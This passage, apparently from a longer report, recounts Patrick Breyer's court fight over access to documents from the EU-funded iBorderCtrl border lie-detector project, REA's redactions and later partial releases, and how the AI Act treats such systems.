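Breyer read the first of the disputed documents in full before the General Court had ruled on any of them. He removed REA's redactions from D7.3, the first communication plan, with help from an IT expert, according to AlgorithmWatch. On 23 March 2021 he sent the unredacted copy to the court. He also published the text on his website.

### The communication plan without its redactions

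iBorderCtrl's *D7.3 Dissemination and communication plan* (2017) runs to 38 pages and dates from September 2017, a year into the project. ITTI, a Polish company in the consortium, edited it, and twelve other members contributed. A press release of April 2021, Patrick Breyer's *Big brother „video lie detector“*, quotes the passages that REA had blacked out. In them the consortium acknowledged that "a statutory legal basis will be required" before border authorities could use deception detection and some of the other technologies. "To foster such legal reforms", it planned to present its work to members of parliament, the Commission and border authorities.

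*EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021), an article about the restored text, adds that the hoped-for reforms also concerned the automated analysis of travellers' Twitter accounts. European Dynamics, the company that led the project, presented it in Warsaw to Frontex, the EU's border agency, and other project members planned to show their modules to national border authorities. Leibniz University Hannover, which carried out the project's ethics research, was to publicise the results on its blog and social media.

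The consortium was less confident about the general public. It thought that some people would reject the technologies outright on ethical grounds and that a robust majority in favour was unlikely. It also feared that a controversial debate might "hamper the implementation of policies required for iBorderCtrl". The General Court later said that the public has an interest in this kind of debate.

Patrick Breyer quotes the Commission as saying publicly that the project "did not envisage the piloting or deployment of an actually working system". Read narrowly, this is compatible with the plan. The consortium wrote on its website that risks to fundamental rights needed more research and mitigation "before a concept goes live" (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2021). But the project's members were already planning how to get the law changed, so it is hard to describe later use as a remote possibility.

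Breyer said that EU research money was "in fact used to lobby for legislative changes". The plan does not prove this, because it records what the consortium intended two years before the project ended. Apart from the Frontex presentation, the published extracts do not show which meetings took place. According to Breyer, Johansson denied in a written answer that any lobbying took place. Horizon 2020 obliged participants to disseminate their results, and policymakers are an obvious audience. But unlike ordinary dissemination, this plan had the stated purpose of changing the law.

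Under the December 2021 judgment, REA should probably have released the passages on legislators anyway, because the court protected only the strategy for approaching possible business partners. Breyer therefore seems to have uncovered by technical means passages that he would have won access to in court.

### The court's response and the costs

The EU General Court found that Breyer still had an interest in a ruling even though the redactions had been removed (paragraphs 156 to 160). An applicant who already has a document may have nothing to gain from a judgment about it, but REA had neither released the full text nor withdrawn its refusal, and Breyer was entitled to know whether that refusal was lawful.

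The court nevertheless criticised Breyer for bypassing the procedure for access to documents and for not waiting to learn whether he could obtain the text lawfully. In paragraph 209 it called his submission entirely irrelevant to the outcome and said it had caused REA needless expense, because the agency had to prepare written observations, which it filed on 20 May 2021. Breyer therefore had to pay both sides' costs for that exchange. Of the remaining costs, he paid half of his own, and REA paid the other half and all of its own.

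The judges already had the unredacted plan from REA, so Breyer's copy gave them no new text. But he had also submitted it to support his argument on the overriding public interest. The court then accepted that iBorderCtrl's only purpose was to test technology, without discussing the consortium's plans for new legislation.

### What REA released after the judgment

In September 2023, when the Court of Justice ruled on his appeal, Breyer published the documents that REA had released after the 2021 judgment. AlgorithmWatch counts about 45 documents and describes them as "very partially released".

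The partial access revealed little of substance in the ethics reports. In D1.1, REA blacked out details on stigmatisation, profiling, automated decision-making, measures to reduce risk and "compliance with legal obligations". It blacked out almost all of D1.2, which AlgorithmWatch called a "textbook example of completely useless disclosure". The hidden passages in D1.2 deal with the ethical implications of false positives, the effects on the individual compared with those on other travellers, cultural and religious implications, and the risk indicators and thresholds that the consortium proposed.

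Most of these topics match what the court had allowed REA to protect. But REA blacked out almost all of D1.2, which fits poorly with the court's finding that the ethics and legal reports also contained general background from public sources. Outsiders cannot check whether REA redacted the right passages without seeing the redacted text.

In his September 2023 press release, Patrick Breyer wrote that the released parts "prove" that everyone involved knew the use of the lie detector would be illegal and unethical, but he quoted no passage in support. The sentence in D7.3 about a statutory legal basis supports a narrower claim, that the consortium knew border authorities could not use the technology under existing law. It does not show that the consortium thought the technology was unethical.

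AlgorithmWatch later repeated Breyer's request word for word and received redacted versions of D8.1, D8.3, D8.4, D8.5 and D8.7, the five management and progress reports that the General Court had allowed REA to withhold completely. REA therefore released more than the judgment required. In the section of D8.4 on monitoring ethical issues, only a generic introduction is legible. In D8.5, the consortium wrote that its members were already advertising expanded services based on the project, and that iBorderCtrl had many of the features planned for two EU systems, one for recording travellers' entries and exits and one for screening visa-free travellers in advance.

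AlgorithmWatch also obtained two documents on the software platform, D4.1 and D4.2, that Breyer had not requested. REA redacted almost none of the technical description of the IT infrastructure in D4.1. It explains, for example, that a traveller would receive a QR code after registering, and that an officer would scan the code at the border to retrieve the data. It also describes a module that would collect data from the Twitter accounts of consenting travellers. The consortium wrote in D4.1 that it had developed each part to allow "quick real world deployment" once the funding ended.

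This is a strange result for an exception that protects commercial interests. REA released much of the material on the software's structure but withheld most of the discussion of stigmatisation, although a competitor would presumably learn more from the software's structure. This may be because different officials handled the requests at different times, or because the valuable know-how was in the algorithms rather than the platform around them.

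It is unclear whether REA ever decided on the authorisation documents, the part of the request it had left unanswered. Neither Breyer nor AlgorithmWatch mentions such a decision. *iborderctrl-Forschungsprojekt (Horizon 2020)*, Breyer's public correspondence with the Commission and REA on the website AsktheEU, contains no messages after the January 2019 decision. However, the roughly 45 documents far outnumber the nine deliverables that the judgment opened in whole or in part, so some may come from the authorisation file.

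### Error rates and trial results

Breyer asked Commissioner Johansson what share of people the software classified as potential liars, how often it was wrong, and whether it was wrong more often for some groups. She replied that detailed results were not yet available. On 31 March 2020, a day after one of her answers, Breyer issued a press release with a headline saying that the EU "won't answer". In a later briefing, which he attached to his statement on the judgment, he wrote that after two questions the Commissioner "had to admit" that the project had not evaluated any of these points.

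If Breyer's later account is right and nobody measured the error rate, the General Court's answer to him fails on the most important question, because the published results could not include that rate. Any figures that do exist are still not public. More than five years after the project ended, AlgorithmWatch reported that it had no access to the deliverables on how the pilot tests worked and what they found. The CORDIS summary mentions "very interesting and promising results of individual modules" but gives no numbers.

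In 2019, the Commission defended the science by saying that independent experts had reviewed the proposal and confirmed the "statistical significance" of the deception detector. According to Patrick Breyer, the Commission refused to release that evaluation. In a 2024 paper quoted by AlgorithmWatch, Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer noted that most participants in the small published tests were white Europeans. They found no sign in the published record that anyone had checked the results on larger, independent samples before the EU funded the project.

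The research continued in TRESSPASS, a project on assessing travellers' risk that built on iBorderCtrl's results and received about €8 million from the EU. One of its modules analyses video of interviews for small movements of the face and body that might indicate insincerity or nervousness. A technology can therefore pass from one publicly funded project to the next while officials still describe it as research, and each new project has its own confidential deliverables.

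### The end of the confidentiality period

The duty of secrecy in the grant agreement expired on 31 August 2023, a week before the Court of Justice ruled. The case concerned a refusal from January 2019, so the expiry could not help Breyer.

In paragraph 35 of its judgment, the EU General Court restated that anyone may ask again for documents that an agency has refused to release. The agency must then examine whether changes in the law or the facts mean that the refusal is no longer justified. Such changes include the end of a contractual duty of secrecy and the ageing of the information.

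The expiry of a confidentiality label does not by itself compel disclosure, because the label alone could not justify a refusal. The commercial-interests exception also has no fixed end date tied to the contract. But REA can no longer cite a current duty of secrecy as a sign that the contents are sensitive. It would have to explain what a competitor could still gain from, for example, a progress report written in 2017.

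Breyer's public correspondence contains no second request. The closest known test is a request by AlgorithmWatch, which does not give its date or report whether REA took the expiry into account. The request was one of a series that AlgorithmWatch sent over about a year and a half, up to October 2024. That month, *The Automation of Fortress Europe* (Chiusi, 2024) reported that information on ethical risks and legal compliance was still hidden in the iBorderCtrl documents.

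### REA's handling of newer requests

AlgorithmWatch's experience with other border projects suggests that the judgment did not make REA much more open. For NESTOR, a €5 million border surveillance project, REA released a grant agreement with 170 consecutive pages blacked out. Chiusi found that across several projects REA consistently withheld test results, assessments of risk and misuse, and planned countermeasures. The General Court had allowed REA to withhold the same kind of project-specific assessment in D1.2.

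*Automating EU Borders, Broken Checks and Balances* (Chiusi, 2024) describes how REA also relied on public security to withhold information about ROBORDER, a project that developed unmanned vehicles for border patrols. REA first refused to explain how the project evaluated its system's performance, then released that information, but kept the report on planned operations and requirements entirely secret. Under Article 4(1) of the access regulation, an overriding public interest cannot defeat the public security exception, so Breyer could not have used his main argument on appeal in such a case.

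REA also limits the size of requests. According to AlgorithmWatch's *An Offer You Can't Refuse* (2024), REA gave the organisation three working days to agree to a maximum of ten documents per request, and merged three requests on separate projects that covered 20 documents in total. REA said that requests had increased and its staff were overburdened. The access regulation allows an agency to seek a "fair solution" when a request covers a very large number of documents, but even Breyer's original list of 15 deliverables would have exceeded REA's ten-document limit.

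Publication by the projects themselves, the alternative on which the General Court relied, has also proved unreliable. AlgorithmWatch's *No Access to Border Tech* reports that almost none of the public deliverables from two projects, MELCHIOR and ODYSSEUS, were available, although the projects' timetables listed them as due, and that some project websites suddenly went offline.

### The rules now in force

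Horizon Europe, the research programme that replaced Horizon 2020, keeps the same basic arrangement. Under Article 13 of its model grant agreement, the parties must protect information identified in writing as sensitive, normally until five years after the final payment. The period for iBorderCtrl was four years. The duty still ends where EU or national law requires disclosure, so REA must still apply the access regulation to each document.

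The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, does not ban lie detectors at borders. Its ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, an omission that AlgorithmWatch criticised. Annex III lists "polygraphs or similar tools" used by migration and border authorities as high-risk systems where other law permits their use, so the Act does not supply the legal basis the consortium was hoping for. Developers and authorities will have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight, but under Article 49 these systems will be registered in a non-public part of the EU database. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for such systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

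Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into use, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act therefore does not apply to a laboratory study of a lie detector, but it would apply to a trial on actual travellers at a border crossing. Whether it applied to a project like iBorderCtrl would depend largely on who took part in the trials, which Breyer and REA disputed in court.
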